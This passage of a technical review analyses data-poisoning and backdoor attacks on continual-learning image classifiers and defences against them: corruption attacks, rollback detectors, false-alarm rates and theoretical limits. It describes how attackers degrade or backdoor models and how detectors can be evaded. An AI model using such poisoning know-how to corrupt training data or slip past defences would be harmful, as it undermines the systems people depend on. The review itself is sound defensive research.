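where $I$ leaves $r$ as it is. A backdoor that lies entirely within the protected directions makes $r_{\text{allowed}}$ zero, so the repair does nothing. Attacks anchored in features that every task needs come close to this case. Nguyen and colleagues included two learners that restrict updates to their prompts in a similar way, and the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on both, even after 20 tasks.

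The theory in *BadGCL* points to a related difficulty. Li and colleagues assume, for graph networks, that

$$\|g_{\text{trigger}} - g_{\text{clean}}\| \le C\,s$$

where $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is the weight change that training on triggered inputs calls for, $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the change that the same inputs without the trigger would call for if they carried the attacker's label, $s$ is the largest shift that the trigger causes in the representation, and $C$ is a constant. When the shift is small, the two changes are nearly the same. A defender who trains the model to stop giving triggered inputs the attacker's label then also moves the clean versions away from that label, which does harm if they really belong to that class. This is an assumption in a proof, not a measurement, but it describes the kind of trigger that would be hardest to remove cleanly.

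Repair should do less damage when the backdoor depends on a part of the model that clean inputs rarely use. In one of the prompt experiments, triggered images best matched a single prompt, the one that clean images matched least. The longer version suggests deleting such prompts, or raising an alarm when suspect images repeatedly match the same ones, but it tests neither idea. Deleting a rarely used prompt should do little harm to old tasks, even those whose data are gone. An attacker who expected this could try to steer triggered images to frequently used prompts, and in CODA-Prompt, where every image uses the whole pool, there may be no single prompt to delete.

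## Experiments in which one task is poisoned and the defender must notice

Repair is easiest right after the poisoned task, when no later task depends on it and the defender may still have the weights from before the attack. But the defender has to notice the attack then, often with only the new task's data to inspect.

Early attacks on continual learners assumed a well-informed attacker. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who poisons a new task to damage the model's performance on an earlier one. This attacker needs access to the model and to data from several tasks. The attack exploits the fact that regularisation-based methods keep little earlier data, so the operator can't track how well the model still does on each old task.

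The attacker in *BrainWash* doesn't need data from earlier tasks, because they can reconstruct approximate old images from the model. One version of the attack ignores accuracy on the new task, while a "cautious" version tries to keep it high in case the operator checks. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with EWC and the larger of two noise levels, the cautious version lowered backward transfer from −5.2 to −24.7 points. It also cut accuracy on the new task from 68% to 42%, so an operator with clean test images would probably have noticed.

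Random noise of the same maximum size requires no access to the model, but it still changed backward transfer to −12.2. With RWalk, another regularisation-based method, random noise caused more forgetting (−25.5) than the version of the attack that ignored new-task accuracy (−21.6).

### One supplier and a blur filter

Pawlak and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker could do with crude data corruption alone. Their attacker supplies the data for one task but can't see the model or any other task, and doesn't know when the learner will use the data. Of the six earlier attacks they list, four needed data from several tasks and four needed access to the model. Only Kang and colleagues' attack on generative replay needed neither.

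The attacker applies ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, noise or heavy compression. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, blurring one of the poisoned task's two classes lowered LwF's accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. When Pawlak and colleagues trained a model on all the data at once, with the same class blurred, accuracy on those other tasks changed by less than half a point. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a continual learner and a model trained once.

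The difference probably comes from which other images the model trains on alongside the blurred ones. During the poisoned task, every blurred image belongs to one class and every sharp image to the other, so the model can separate the two classes by sharpness alone. At the end of training, it almost never chose the blurred class and chose the sharp one far too often. Test images from all the other tasks are sharp too, which would explain why the model put many of them in the sharp class. In joint training, the model trains on sharp images from the eight other classes at the same time, so sharpness can't identify any single class.

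Joint training sometimes suffered more harm in total. Blurring both classes lowered the jointly trained model's accuracy by an average of 18.2 points over all five tasks, compared with 2.7 under LwF, because the joint model lost nearly all its accuracy on the poisoned task. Continual learning changed where the harm fell. Once the earlier data are gone, a moderate loss on every earlier task is much harder to find than a class the model never recognises, which a few clean test images can reveal.

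Pawlak and colleagues ran a larger test on CIFAR-100, with a first task of 50 classes followed by five tasks of ten classes each, and poisoned the fourth task. The table shows the change in final accuracy under LwF, in percentage points. The approximate figures are derived from the averages over all six tasks.

| Corruption of the fourth task | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
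|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur in every class | −16.2 | about −13 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| Blur in half the classes | −17.4 | −7.1 | −7.4 | −8.9 |
| Five corruptions across every class | −33.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −8.3 |
| Five corruptions across half the classes | −14.4 | about −3.5 | −4.4 | −5.6 |

Using one type of corruption harmed other tasks more than using a mixture, perhaps because it gives the model one consistent false clue. Pawlak and colleagues describe corrupting half the classes as a stronger attack than corrupting all of them. With blur on CIFAR-100, corrupting half did more harm to the poisoned task and later ones, but less to earlier tasks and less overall. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 20 classes in the poisoned task, overall performance fell by 11.6 points when every class was blurred and by 6.2 when half were.

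The evidence that attacks harm later tasks comes mainly from LwF and a similar method, Learning without Memorizing. Under EWC, the same four attacks on CIFAR-100 changed accuracy on later tasks by between −0.6 and +1.7 points. But EWC is a poor test case in the class-incremental setting because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 18.2% without any attack, which left little room for it to fall.

The attack also works well only if the attacker corrupts nearly all the images in the chosen classes. Corrupting 80% of them did much less damage than corrupting all of them, and the mildest of five blur levels had almost no effect on other tasks. An attacker who can alter only a small share of a supplier's images would therefore gain little from this method. Poisoning the first task did the most damage, but the defender also has the most control over that task.

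### Stronger protection moves the damage

If poisoning works by changing the model, a learner that resists change should be safer. Pawlak and colleagues tested this by varying $\lambda$, the weight that LwF gives to preserving old outputs, while blurring half the classes in the poisoned task.

With $\lambda = 1$, the attack cost 3.1 points on earlier tasks and 12.6 on later ones. With $\lambda = 10$, it cost 7.1 and 7.4. Three of the five clean tasks came before the attack and two came after it, so the average loss per clean task was

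$$\frac{3(3.1)+2(12.6)}{5} = 6.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3(7.1)+2(7.4)}{5} = 7.2$$

Stronger regularisation thus moved the damage from later tasks to earlier ones without reducing the average. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that lower plasticity means a lower risk from this type of poisoning. That must be true if the weights can't change at all, but in these results the damage to earlier tasks increased as plasticity fell.

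There are two plausible reasons. A more strongly regularised model retains more accuracy on its earlier tasks, so it has more to lose. The second reason is that LwF preserves the old network's outputs only on the new task's images. When those images are blurred, a larger $\lambda$ makes the model match the old outputs on blurred images more closely, which may do little to preserve its outputs on sharp ones.

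*BrainWash* reports a different pattern under EWC, where a stronger penalty slightly reduced the forgetting that the attack caused. EWC protects weights directly, so corrupted images can't spoil its record of the old task in the same way. But the stronger penalty also substantially reduced the model's overall performance, and Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues don't consider it an efficient defence.

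### When the damage appears later

With a memory of clean examples, the harm from blurring stayed within the poisoned task, but that protection depends on the kind of attack. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studies attackers who corrupt one task to prevent the model from learning a later one. In the simplest attack, the first of two tasks contains, for example, 2s labelled as 9s. By the time the real 9s arrive with correct labels, the model has already learned to label 2s as 9s.

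On MNIST, this lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 points, even though the learner, iCaRL, stores and replays examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by up to 40 points in a network that adds a new feature extractor for each task. Two methods with a replay memory also lost a lot of accuracy on all but one of the classes tested. The memory probably helped less here because it stored the mislabelled 2s and replayed them as 9s. Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* that an attacker who sees only the model's final answers can also target the stored examples themselves.

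In the simplest attack, the attacker has to know a label that a later task will use. Kluss and Bunzel changed every label in the poisoned task, so a defender who expected 2s and received a batch labelled 9 could catch the attack by checking the labels. Their subtler attacks altered fewer than half the images but required access to the model. When these attacks targeted the next task, the results were mixed, and the model sometimes learned that task better than without the attack. All the experiments used the same order of tasks, so it is unclear how much the results depend on which classes come first.

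The delay is a problem for the defender even if the attack is crude, because a test of the current task can't measure harm to a class the model hasn't been trained on yet.

### Why the usual checks miss a poisoned task

Filters that look for a suspicious minority fail here, because the attacker supplies the whole task and can corrupt every image in a class. Testing accuracy on held-out images doesn't help much either, because in practice the defender sets them aside from the new task's data, so they are as blurred as the rest. Blurring half the classes in the poisoned CIFAR-100 task lowered accuracy on that task's clean test images from 78.9% to 52.2%. But the defender would see only the accuracy on the corrupted held-out images, and Pawlak and colleagues found that this still looked reasonable.

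Nobody knows beforehand what accuracy a new task should reach. Ten new classes may be harder to tell apart than the previous ten, so a somewhat lower score doesn't prove poisoning. Without data from earlier tasks, the defender also can't check whether the model has become worse at them.

A separate clean test set would solve much of this, but it has to be very clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of poison in the reference data that a defence relies on. One poisoned image among 100 cut a detector's catch rate from 99.95% to 3.11%. Eight among 1,000 raised the attack success rate after cleaning with I-BAU from 13% to 82%.

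Their own method searches a contaminated dataset for a clean subset by looking for a split where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. It assumes that poisoned and clean images follow different distributions. The method found entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks, but a task in which every image is blurred has no clean subset.

### Rolling back a task

Pawlak and colleagues propose checking how much the model itself changes. The procedure has four steps:

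1. Save the model's weights before training on the new task.
2. Train on the task as usual.
3. Pass the task's images through the old and new models, and compare their average activations layer by layer.
4. If the change exceeds a threshold, restore the saved weights, skip the task and continue with the next one.

For the comparison, the system adds up the changes from the first layer to the last and measures how steeply the total rises. Let $d_l$ be the change at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers. If the layers are one unit apart on a graph of this running total, the angle of the line from the first point to the last is

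$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L} d_l\right)$$

A steeper angle means a larger average change per layer. To set the threshold $\alpha$, the defender trains several times on an early task assumed to be clean, using a different random seed each time. In the main test, $\alpha$ was the largest angle from those runs, and the system flagged a later task if $\beta > \alpha$.

A defender can use rollback without knowing what the poison did. Restoring the old weights removes everything the model learned from the suspect task, whereas fine-tuning may leave part of an attack behind. But the defender has to roll back quickly. If the defender discovers at the end of task 5 that task 3 was poisoned, restoring the weights from task 2 also removes what the model learned from tasks 4 and 5, and a learner that stores no examples can't train on those tasks again.

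The test measures the size of a change, not its cause. All the clean tasks in the trial came from CIFAR-100, so none of them involved a new camera or different lighting. An honest supplier who switched to a camera that takes blurred pictures could send the same images as the attacker, and the system would roll back the update in both cases. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a related detector that compares successive updates and rolls back when its score reaches a set multiple of the recent average.

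A small change doesn't prove that a task is clean, either. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) found that poisoned and benign fine-tuning changed a model's weights in nearly identical ways. Pawlak and colleagues compare activations rather than weights, but an attack that needs only a small change could pass either test.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a language model's outputs, so *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses the comparison with the original model only to decide where to look. It first finds the tasks on which the tuned model differs most from the original, then searches the tuned model's answers on those tasks for text that keeps recurring and never appears in the original's answers. Pawlak and colleagues' detector has no second step of this kind.

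### How many alarms would be false

Under automatic rollback, a false alarm makes the system discard a clean task, so it never learns that task's classes. The number of false alarms depends on both the detector's quality and how common poisoned tasks are.

With its threshold set at the largest clean angle, the detector caught 80% of the attacks that blurred every class, with an overall accuracy of 92.3%, and 60% of those that blurred half the classes, with an overall accuracy of 86.2%. Pawlak and colleagues write that 8% of the test tasks were poisoned. If so, about half the alarms in the first case and two thirds in the second were false.

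The detailed results in their appendix don't fit that mix. They fit a test with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, in which the detector wrongly flagged one clean task:

$$\frac{44+16}{65} = 92.3\%, \qquad \frac{44+12}{65} = 86.2\%$$

The appendix also gives 97.8% accuracy on clean tasks (44 out of 45), so the false-alarm rate was 2.2%. The count of 45 clean tasks implies that about 31% of the test tasks were poisoned.

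To estimate what would happen if 8% of tasks were really poisoned, let $\pi$ be the poisoned share of tasks, $t$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the share of clean tasks flagged. The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi t}$$

With $\pi = 0.08$ and $f = 1/45$, this gives 24% for blur in every class and 30% for blur in half the classes. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds from the appendix.

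| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged | Attacks caught: every class / half | False share of alarms: every class / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 1 of 45 | 80% / 60% | 24% / 30% |
| 90th percentile of the clean angles | 1 of 45 | 85% / 70% | 23% / 27% |
| Largest angle minus the interquartile range | 4 of 45 | 95% / 70% | 52% / 59% |
| 75th percentile of the clean angles | 9 of 45 | 95% / 80% | 71% / 74% |

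One false alarm in 45 clean tasks is too little evidence to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.06% to 12%. At the upper end, 63% of alarms for blur in every class would be false, and 69% for blur in half the classes. The real uncertainty is larger, because the clean tasks reused the same 100 classes in different combinations.

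Poisoned tasks may be much rarer than 8%. If 1% of tasks were poisoned, the 2.2% false-alarm rate would make 73% and 79% of the alarms false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls ignoring this rarity the base-rate fallacy. In its example, a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless cases. With 100 harmless cases for every attack, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

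Arp and colleagues also warn against choosing a threshold by its results on the test data, which can make a detector look better than it will be in use. Pawlak and colleagues compared five thresholds on the test tasks and found that the 90th percentile worked best, but another threshold might work better on new tasks.

With the original threshold, a stream of 100 tasks in which eight had half their classes blurred would produce about seven alarms, five correct and two false, and three attacks would be missed. With so few alarms, someone could look at the images before deciding on a rollback, and blur strong enough to cause serious damage is usually visible. Inspection would work less well against subtler poison. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting changed labels but did little better than chance when an attacker had made slight changes to the images and left the labels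 alone.

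## Mathematical limits on telling an attack from a real change

A detector can tell an attack from a real change only if the two produce different data. Suppose a model has to learn one number from 100 tasks, of which 50 give the value 0 and 50 give the value 1. Either the true number is 0 and an attacker altered the tasks that give 1, or the true number is 1 and the attacker altered the tasks that give 0. The data are the same in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Adding more tasks wouldn't help if the split stayed even.

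Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use this symmetry to explain why learning can be impossible when half of a dataset is fake. The example is a special case, because the attacker must control half of the tasks and make them agree on one false value. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask more generally which attacks a continual learner can withstand.

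### Attacker against defender

Hu and Duan study regularisation-based methods, which fit each new task while staying near the old weights. After task $t$, the weights are

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \left\{ L_t(w) + \frac{1}{2}\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1}) \right\}$$

where $L_t$ is the average error on the new task's data and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the learner resists change in each direction. A diagonal $H_t$ gives every weight its own spring, as in EWC. An infinitely large $H_t$ freezes the model, which amounts to rejecting the task.

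The attacker knows the current model and the new task's data, and adds a perturbation $\eta_t$ to the data of the tasks they choose to poison. The defender chooses $H_t$. Each side works against the other:

$$\min_{H_t}\ \max_{\eta_t}\ R_t(w_t) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\eta_t\|^2 \le M$$

$M$ is the attacker's budget for one task. $R_t$ is the excess risk, which is the model's total expected error over all tasks so far minus the lowest total any single model could reach. Neither side can compute $R_t$, partly because the earlier data are gone, so Hu and Duan approximate it from the curvature of the error.

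An attack can be described by how many tasks it poisons, how large its budget is, and whether it shifts the average of the data or only adds noise around that average. Let $T$ be the total number of tasks, $K$ the number that the attacker poisons, and $M$ the attacker's budget. An attack is frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays fixed as $T$ grows. It is bounded if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$.

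| Tasks poisoned | Budget per task | Average shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Constant share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Error bound of order $K^2/T$ |
| Constant share | Bounded | No | Error bound of order $M/T$ in a special case |

### Why frequent shifts defeat the learner

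The proof of the impossibility theorem again uses a model that learns one number. With squared error and one reported value $y_t$ per task, the update becomes a weighted average of the old model and the new value:

$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\,y_t, \qquad c_t = \frac{H_t}{1+H_t}$$

Unlike the attacker in the two-world example, who altered half of the tasks, this attacker adds the same constant $\Delta$ to every one. If $w^*$ is the true number, the average error after $T$ tasks is

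$$\mathbb{E}[w_T] - w^* = \Delta + (c_1c_2\cdots c_T)\,(w_0-w^*-\Delta)$$

If the product of the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the model retains nothing of its starting point and ends up wrong by $\Delta$. If the product doesn't shrink to zero, the model never fully learns the right answer, even from clean data. No choice of $H_t$ avoids both problems.

An attacker can also succeed with noise that has no shift, if the noise is large enough. The final model is a weighted average of the tasks, and equal weights are the best defence against independent noise of equal size, because they divide its variance by the number of tasks, $T$. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows in proportion to $T$, the error never disappears.

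The theorem states that, for some problems, no regularisation-based method can guarantee convergence under these attacks. In the abstract, Hu and Duan make the stronger claim that no defence succeeds when an attacker poisons a constant share of tasks in either way. A constant share could be 10%, but in the proof the attacker poisons every task, and it is much easier to show that defences fail in that case.

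An attacker who controls a small share of the tasks can still cause a permanent error. Suppose each task supplies one yes/no label, and the attacker controls each task with probability 10%. If the true share of "yes" is 50% and the attacker always answers "yes", then 55% of the labels are "yes". The result is also 55% if the true share is 61.1% and the attacker always answers "no". If the defender can't rule out either case, any estimate will be wrong by at least 5.6 percentage points in one of them, however many labels arrive. For an attacker who controls each task with probability $q$, the gap between the two true shares is $q/(1-q)$, and the minimum error is half that gap.

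The same expression appears in Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), which studies a detector that keeps a running average of past data and accepts new points within a fixed radius of it. An attacker tries to move that average towards malicious data. If the attacker supplies a share $q$ of the points, and honest data don't drift, the expected displacement never exceeds $q/(1-q)$ radii. The limit is 0.11 radii for an attacker with 10% of the points, one radius at 50% and nine at 90%.

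So "no convergence" can mean a useless model or one with a small permanent error. The difference matters a lot to a defender, but Hu and Duan's test of defensibility is only whether the error goes to zero, so both models fail it.

The all-tasks construction also provides little evidence about whether continual learning is harder to defend than a fixed model. If the true number is 0 and the attacker adds 1 to every task, the data are identical to clean data with a true number of 1. A model trained once on all 100 tasks together would make the same mistake as a continual learner.

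The proof also contains no legitimate drift, since all its tasks share one true answer. Hu and Duan explain the result by saying that malicious changes become indistinguishable from legitimate ones. They are right about the danger, but the learner in the proof fails even without legitimate changes, which can only make defense harder.

### Comparing two successive updates

When the attacker can poison only a few tasks, the defender can try to find and reject the poisoned ones. A large update is an obvious sign of an attack, but it may also be the recovery from an earlier one.

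In the one-number model with $H_t = 1$, each update moves the model halfway to the new value. If the model has correctly learned 0 and a poisoned task gives the value 10, the model moves to 5. If earlier attacks have moved the model to 10 and a clean task gives the value 0, the model also moves to 5. Both updates have the same size, so a rule that rejected large updates would keep the second model corrupted.

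Hu and Duan's task-to-task detector uses the last two updates together and cancels the influence of everything before them. In the one-number case, its score reduces to

$$d_t = \big|(1+H_t)(w_t-w_{t-1}) - H_{t-1}(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\big| = |y_t - y_{t-1}|$$

The detector therefore compares the two newest tasks and ignores the old model's state. If the corrupted model at 10 receives two clean tasks in a row, it moves to 5 and then to 2.5. The score is $|2(-2.5)-(-5)| = 0$, so the detector raises no alarm. If the correct model at 0 receives a clean task and then a poisoned one, it stays at 0 and then moves to 5. The score is $|2(5)-0| = 10$. For models with many weights, matrices computed from the curvature of the error cancel the old model's state in the directions that both tasks inform.

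The algorithm can't tell from a high score which of the two tasks is poisoned, because 0 followed by 10 scores the same as 10 followed by 0. It discards both and restores the weights from before either task, so in an isolated attack the learner loses a clean task along with the poisoned one. The exact version also has to store $3p^2+2p$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or about three trillion for a million weights. A diagonal approximation reduces this to a small multiple of $p$.

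The guarantee for this detector assumes a linear model and an attacker who changes only the labels. It also assumes that all clean tasks share one true answer and keep supplying information about every weight. The error bound then has order $K^2/(\delta T)$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of any false alarm over the whole sequence.

The one-number case shows where the bound comes from. The defender runs about $T$ tests. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm below $\delta$, without assuming much about the noise, requires a threshold that grows like $\sqrt{T/\delta}$. An attacker can hide a shift of about that size in each poisoned task. But each task has a weight of about $1/T$ in the final model, so $K$ hidden shifts move the model by roughly $K/\sqrt{\delta T}$. Squaring this gives the bound. With ten poisoned tasks, the bound after 1,000 tasks is a tenth of the bound after 100.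 If $K$ grows as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, the bound no longer shrinks.

The guarantee may fail if an attacker adds the same shift to several tasks in a row. The first shifted task raises an alarm, but the later ones match each other and score zero, however large the shift is. The proof limits each poisoned task's shift by what a later score could reveal, but it doesn't account for a second poisoned task that cancels the first. The bound may therefore hold only when there are clean tasks between the poisoned ones.

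The detector treats a lasting honest change in the same way. If the true value moves from 0 to 10, the learner discards the first task after the change and the one before it. The tasks that follow agree with each other, so the learner accepts the new value. That response is correct only if the change is real and not a sustained attack. Raising the threshold so that honest changes of a certain size don't trigger a rollback also lets an attacker shift the value by that amount without triggering one.

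### Frequent noise without a shift

Rejecting poisoned tasks doesn't help when nearly all of them are poisoned, because almost nothing would be left to learn from. But if the attacker adds only noise of limited size, the learner can average it out. When the learner estimates a single number by weighting $T$ tasks equally, noise of variance $M$ in every task adds $M/T$ to the expected squared error.

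A strategic attacker does more damage than ordinary noise by putting the whole budget where the model is most sensitive. With many weights, this is usually a direction about which the tasks contain little information. Hu and Duan's second defence increases $H_t$ in the most exposed directions until the attacker gains equally from any of them. For comparison, the attack adds an error of order

$$\max_j \frac{M}{T\,g_j}$$

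under the version of EWC they analyse, where $g_j$ measures how much information a task contains about direction $j$. One direction with a tiny $g_j$ can dominate this expression. The defence replaces the single worst direction with a weighted average over the protected ones. Both errors fall in proportion to $1/T$, so the defence improves the size of the error rather than the rate at which it falls. The result also covers only linear models in which the set of protected directions stays the same over time.

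The requirement that the noise average to zero excludes many of the attacks in earlier experiments, because an attacker who labels 7s as 6s, or blurs every image in a class, shifts the data in a consistent direction.

The guarantees don't cover backdoors either. An attacker who can change only labels can't add a trigger to an image. An attacker with more access could, but the backdoor may hardly affect the overall accuracy that the excess risk measures. A trigger that never appears in clean data also breaks the assumption that clean tasks keep supplying information about every weight, since no clean task corrects the weights that respond to the trigger.

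### One hundred slices of one collection

To test the detector, Hu and Duan shuffled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and split them into 100 tasks of 500 images each, then did the same with CIFAR-100. The attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks in each dataset, and the detector found all of them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the detector stayed close to its level without an attack, while unprotected EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly. The poisoning on CIFAR-100 was hard to detect from accuracy alone, but the detection score rose sharply at each poisoned task.

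These conditions were favourable because every task was a random slice of the same collection. Consecutive clean tasks differed only by chance, so there was no legitimate drift to interfere with detection. Pawlak and colleagues, who had to deal with false alarms from their own detector, at least tested it on tasks with different classes. Hu and Duan don't report a false-alarm rate.

The attack on CIFAR-100 was also very large. A frozen, pretrained network turned each image into 768 features, and the attacker added 10 to every feature while leaving the labels correct. Over a task of 500 images, the squared changes add up to 38.4 million. The theorem assumes correct features and altered labels, so this experiment applies the method outside the theorem's assumptions and doesn't test the theorem itself. The CIFAR-10 experiment allowed all of the network's weights to change, which is even further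 from the linear theory.

The experiments also did not use the theorem's threshold. On CIFAR-10, the system raised an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. An attacker who knew this rule might have used smaller shifts. The paper's appendix describes restoring the weights from before the current task, which discards only that task, but the algorithm discards two. It is unclear which version produced the accuracy figures.

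Whether iCaRL or EWC did better depended on the attack. iCaRL did better when ten tasks were poisoned. It trained without an EWC penalty, using the current task and a memory of five images per class on CIFAR-100 and ten on CIFAR-10. Once full, the memory supplied half of the training images on CIFAR-100 and a sixth on CIFAR-10. Hu and Duan attribute iCaRL's advantage to the clean stored images, which kept the model from drifting all the way towards the attacker's goal. Most of the memory would have been clean, but probably not all of it, because the system also updated it after poisoned tasks.

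When the attacker could poison every CIFAR-100 task with noise, iCaRL did much worse than EWC. Hu and Duan attribute this to iCaRL having no penalty to limit the effect of noise on sensitive features. Another possible reason is that the stored images now also came from poisoned tasks, so replay no longer supplied a clean reference.

However, the two tests differ in more than how often the attacks occurred. The second attack added noise instead of a shift, and its budget of 2,000 per task was about 1/19,000 of the squared change in the first. Finding the point at which a memory stops helping would require a test that varied only the number of poisoned tasks.

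### Whether a longer history helps

Hu and Duan leave a theory of replay to future work. Storing more data doesn't defend against the all-tasks construction, because every stored example would carry the same shift. Against a weaker attacker, how much past data helps depends on whether what the model should learn changes over time.

If it does, history can be very valuable. Kloft and Laskov compared a detector that averages all past data with one that always gives the same weight to a new point, as if it kept a window of fixed size. Suppose each starts with $n$ clean points and the attacker then supplies every new one. To move the average by $D$ radii, the attacker needs at least

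$$n\,(e^D-1) \quad\text{points with full memory, and}\quad nD \quad\text{points with a fixed window}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 5$, that is about 147,000 points against 5,000. Full memory makes the attack harder because each new point counts for less and less, but this applies to honest points too, so the detector adapts slowly to real changes. After 1,000 honest points from the old conditions and 1,000 from the new ones, its average has moved only halfway to the new conditions. Kloft and Laskov point out that this slow adaptation defeats the purpose of updating the detector.

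Even an unlimited archive leaves some error. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, analysed data that arrive in batches from many sources, a share $q$ of them malicious. For a yes/no label, their result implies that no method can reliably estimate the true share of "yes" to within less than

$$h + \frac{q}{2\sqrt{2k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of examples in a batch and $h$ is how far an honest batch's own rate may lie from the truth. This holds with infinitely many batches and applies to any method. The proof constructs two worlds in which different mixtures of honest and malicious batches produce exactly the same data. With 10% malicious batches of 500 examples each, the attacker contributes only about 0.16 percentage points. If honest batches can differ from the truth by 5 points, the limit is about 5.2 points, nearly all of it due to honest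 variation. Large batches help because a malicious one can't differ much from the honest ones without standing out.

History helps much less if the true value can change. Suppose the observed value is 0 for tasks 1 to 50 and 1 for tasks 51 to 100. Even a defender who has stored the first 50 tasks and knows for certain that they are clean can't tell whether the true value changed or an attacker altered every later task. The attacker can also create this doubt with far fewer tasks. If the observed value is 1 for only the last five, a defender who knows that the true value is constant can dismiss them, but one who expects changes can't yet do so. Five tasks have little effect on an average over the whole sequence, which is what Hu and Duan measure, but they matter a lot for a traffic filter that has to be right about this month.

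Waiting can settle the question if honest tasks keep arriving. Statisticians study this as change point detection, the problem of finding when the average of a sequence moves. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, let an attacker contaminate up to a share $q$ of the data at each time, with $q$ below one half. The attacker can hide real changes or create false ones. In the worst case, no method can reliably locate changes smaller than

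$$2\sigma\sqrt{q}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of honest data, however long the stretches between changes are. At 10% contamination, this is 0.63 standard deviations. For changes larger than a constant multiple of this limit, their own method succeeds given enough data. They also altered part of a series of air-pollution readings from Beijing. An existing robust method, which had found two changes in the original series, now found only the false one. An automatic version of their method found the same two changes with and without the attack.

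In *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how long a defender must wait to detect a change when the data arrive one at a time. For moderate changes, halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the delay. No method can detect changes below a certain size, and that limit is lower when extreme uncontaminated values are rare, because a large contaminated value is then easier to spot.

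Even an enormous change takes time to confirm, because a run of contaminated values could imitate it. If each task has an independent 10% chance of being bad, the probability that five given tasks in a row are all bad is one in 100,000. A defender who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 tasks would therefore have to see the change in about five tasks in a row before accepting it. This calculation relies on the limit on contamination at each time, which rules out an attacker who chooses when to strike and puts all the bad tasks in one run.

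Verified data can resolve some cases that waiting can't. In the opening example, one independently checked task would show which world is real. Charikar and colleagues generalised this idea to datasets that are mostly fake. Their method produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of them accurate, and the defender uses a few verified examples to choose between them. The number of verified examples needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length. The final answer can't be better than the best candidate, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods gave only rough candidates and sets out to fix this.

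For a continual learner, when the data were verified matters as much as their quality. Trusted examples stored in replay memory before task 51 can show that the old answer was 0, but checking whether it is still 0 requires an example verified after task 50.

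## Trials of defences built for continual learning

Lin and colleagues designed a defence that cleans each task's data before the model learns from it. It builds on their frozen backbone with a separate module for each task, and needs no verified images and no stored examples of earlier tasks. In their trial, the backbone was a vision transformer, an image network with 86 million weights. Each module had one fully connected layer and a linear classifier, and added about 0.5 million weights.

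### Filtering, relabelling and routing

For each new task, the system goes through six steps:

1. It marks as suspect any image whose label doesn't belong to the task.
2. It computes the backbone's features for the other images and divides each class into two clusters. The tighter cluster becomes suspect, because images that share a trigger should have more similar features than ordinary images of a class. If the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the class and the class isn't unusually large, the system keeps the whole class.
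3. It trains the new module for five passes on the images that remain.
4. It gives each suspect image a new label, chosen by whichever module is most confident, and accepts the image back only if its gradient agrees with that of the new class.
5. It trains the module for one more pass on the kept and recovered images together.
6. It averages these images' features to get the class prototypes, which it uses to route test images to modules.

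Activation clustering usually treats the smaller cluster as poisoned. Treating the tighter cluster as poisoned works better when the attacker concentrates the poison in one class. A CIFAR-100 task contains 5,000 images, 500 per class, so 5% poisoning means 250 images. If they all carry the same false label, they make up about a third of that class, and at 15% they would outnumber the clean images. But clean images can also form a tight cluster, for example when one camera took most of them. If that cluster is the larger one, the filter discards most of the class.

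The purpose of step 4 is to get useful images back. A triggered 7 that the attacker labelled 6 is harmful, but the same image with its correct label teaches the module to ignore the trigger. To check a new label $y$, the system asks how training on the image would change the classifier's weights for that class. For a linear classifier, this gradient is

$$g(x) = (p_y - 1)\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the feature vector that the classifier receives and $p_y$ is the probability it gives to $y$. The system computes the same gradient for the class's average features, $h_{\text{ref}}$, and accepts the image if the angle between the two gradients is small enough. But $p_y - 1$ is a negative number in both gradients, so it cancels:

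$$\cos\big(g(x),\,g_{\text{ref}}\big) = \cos\big(h(x),\,h_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

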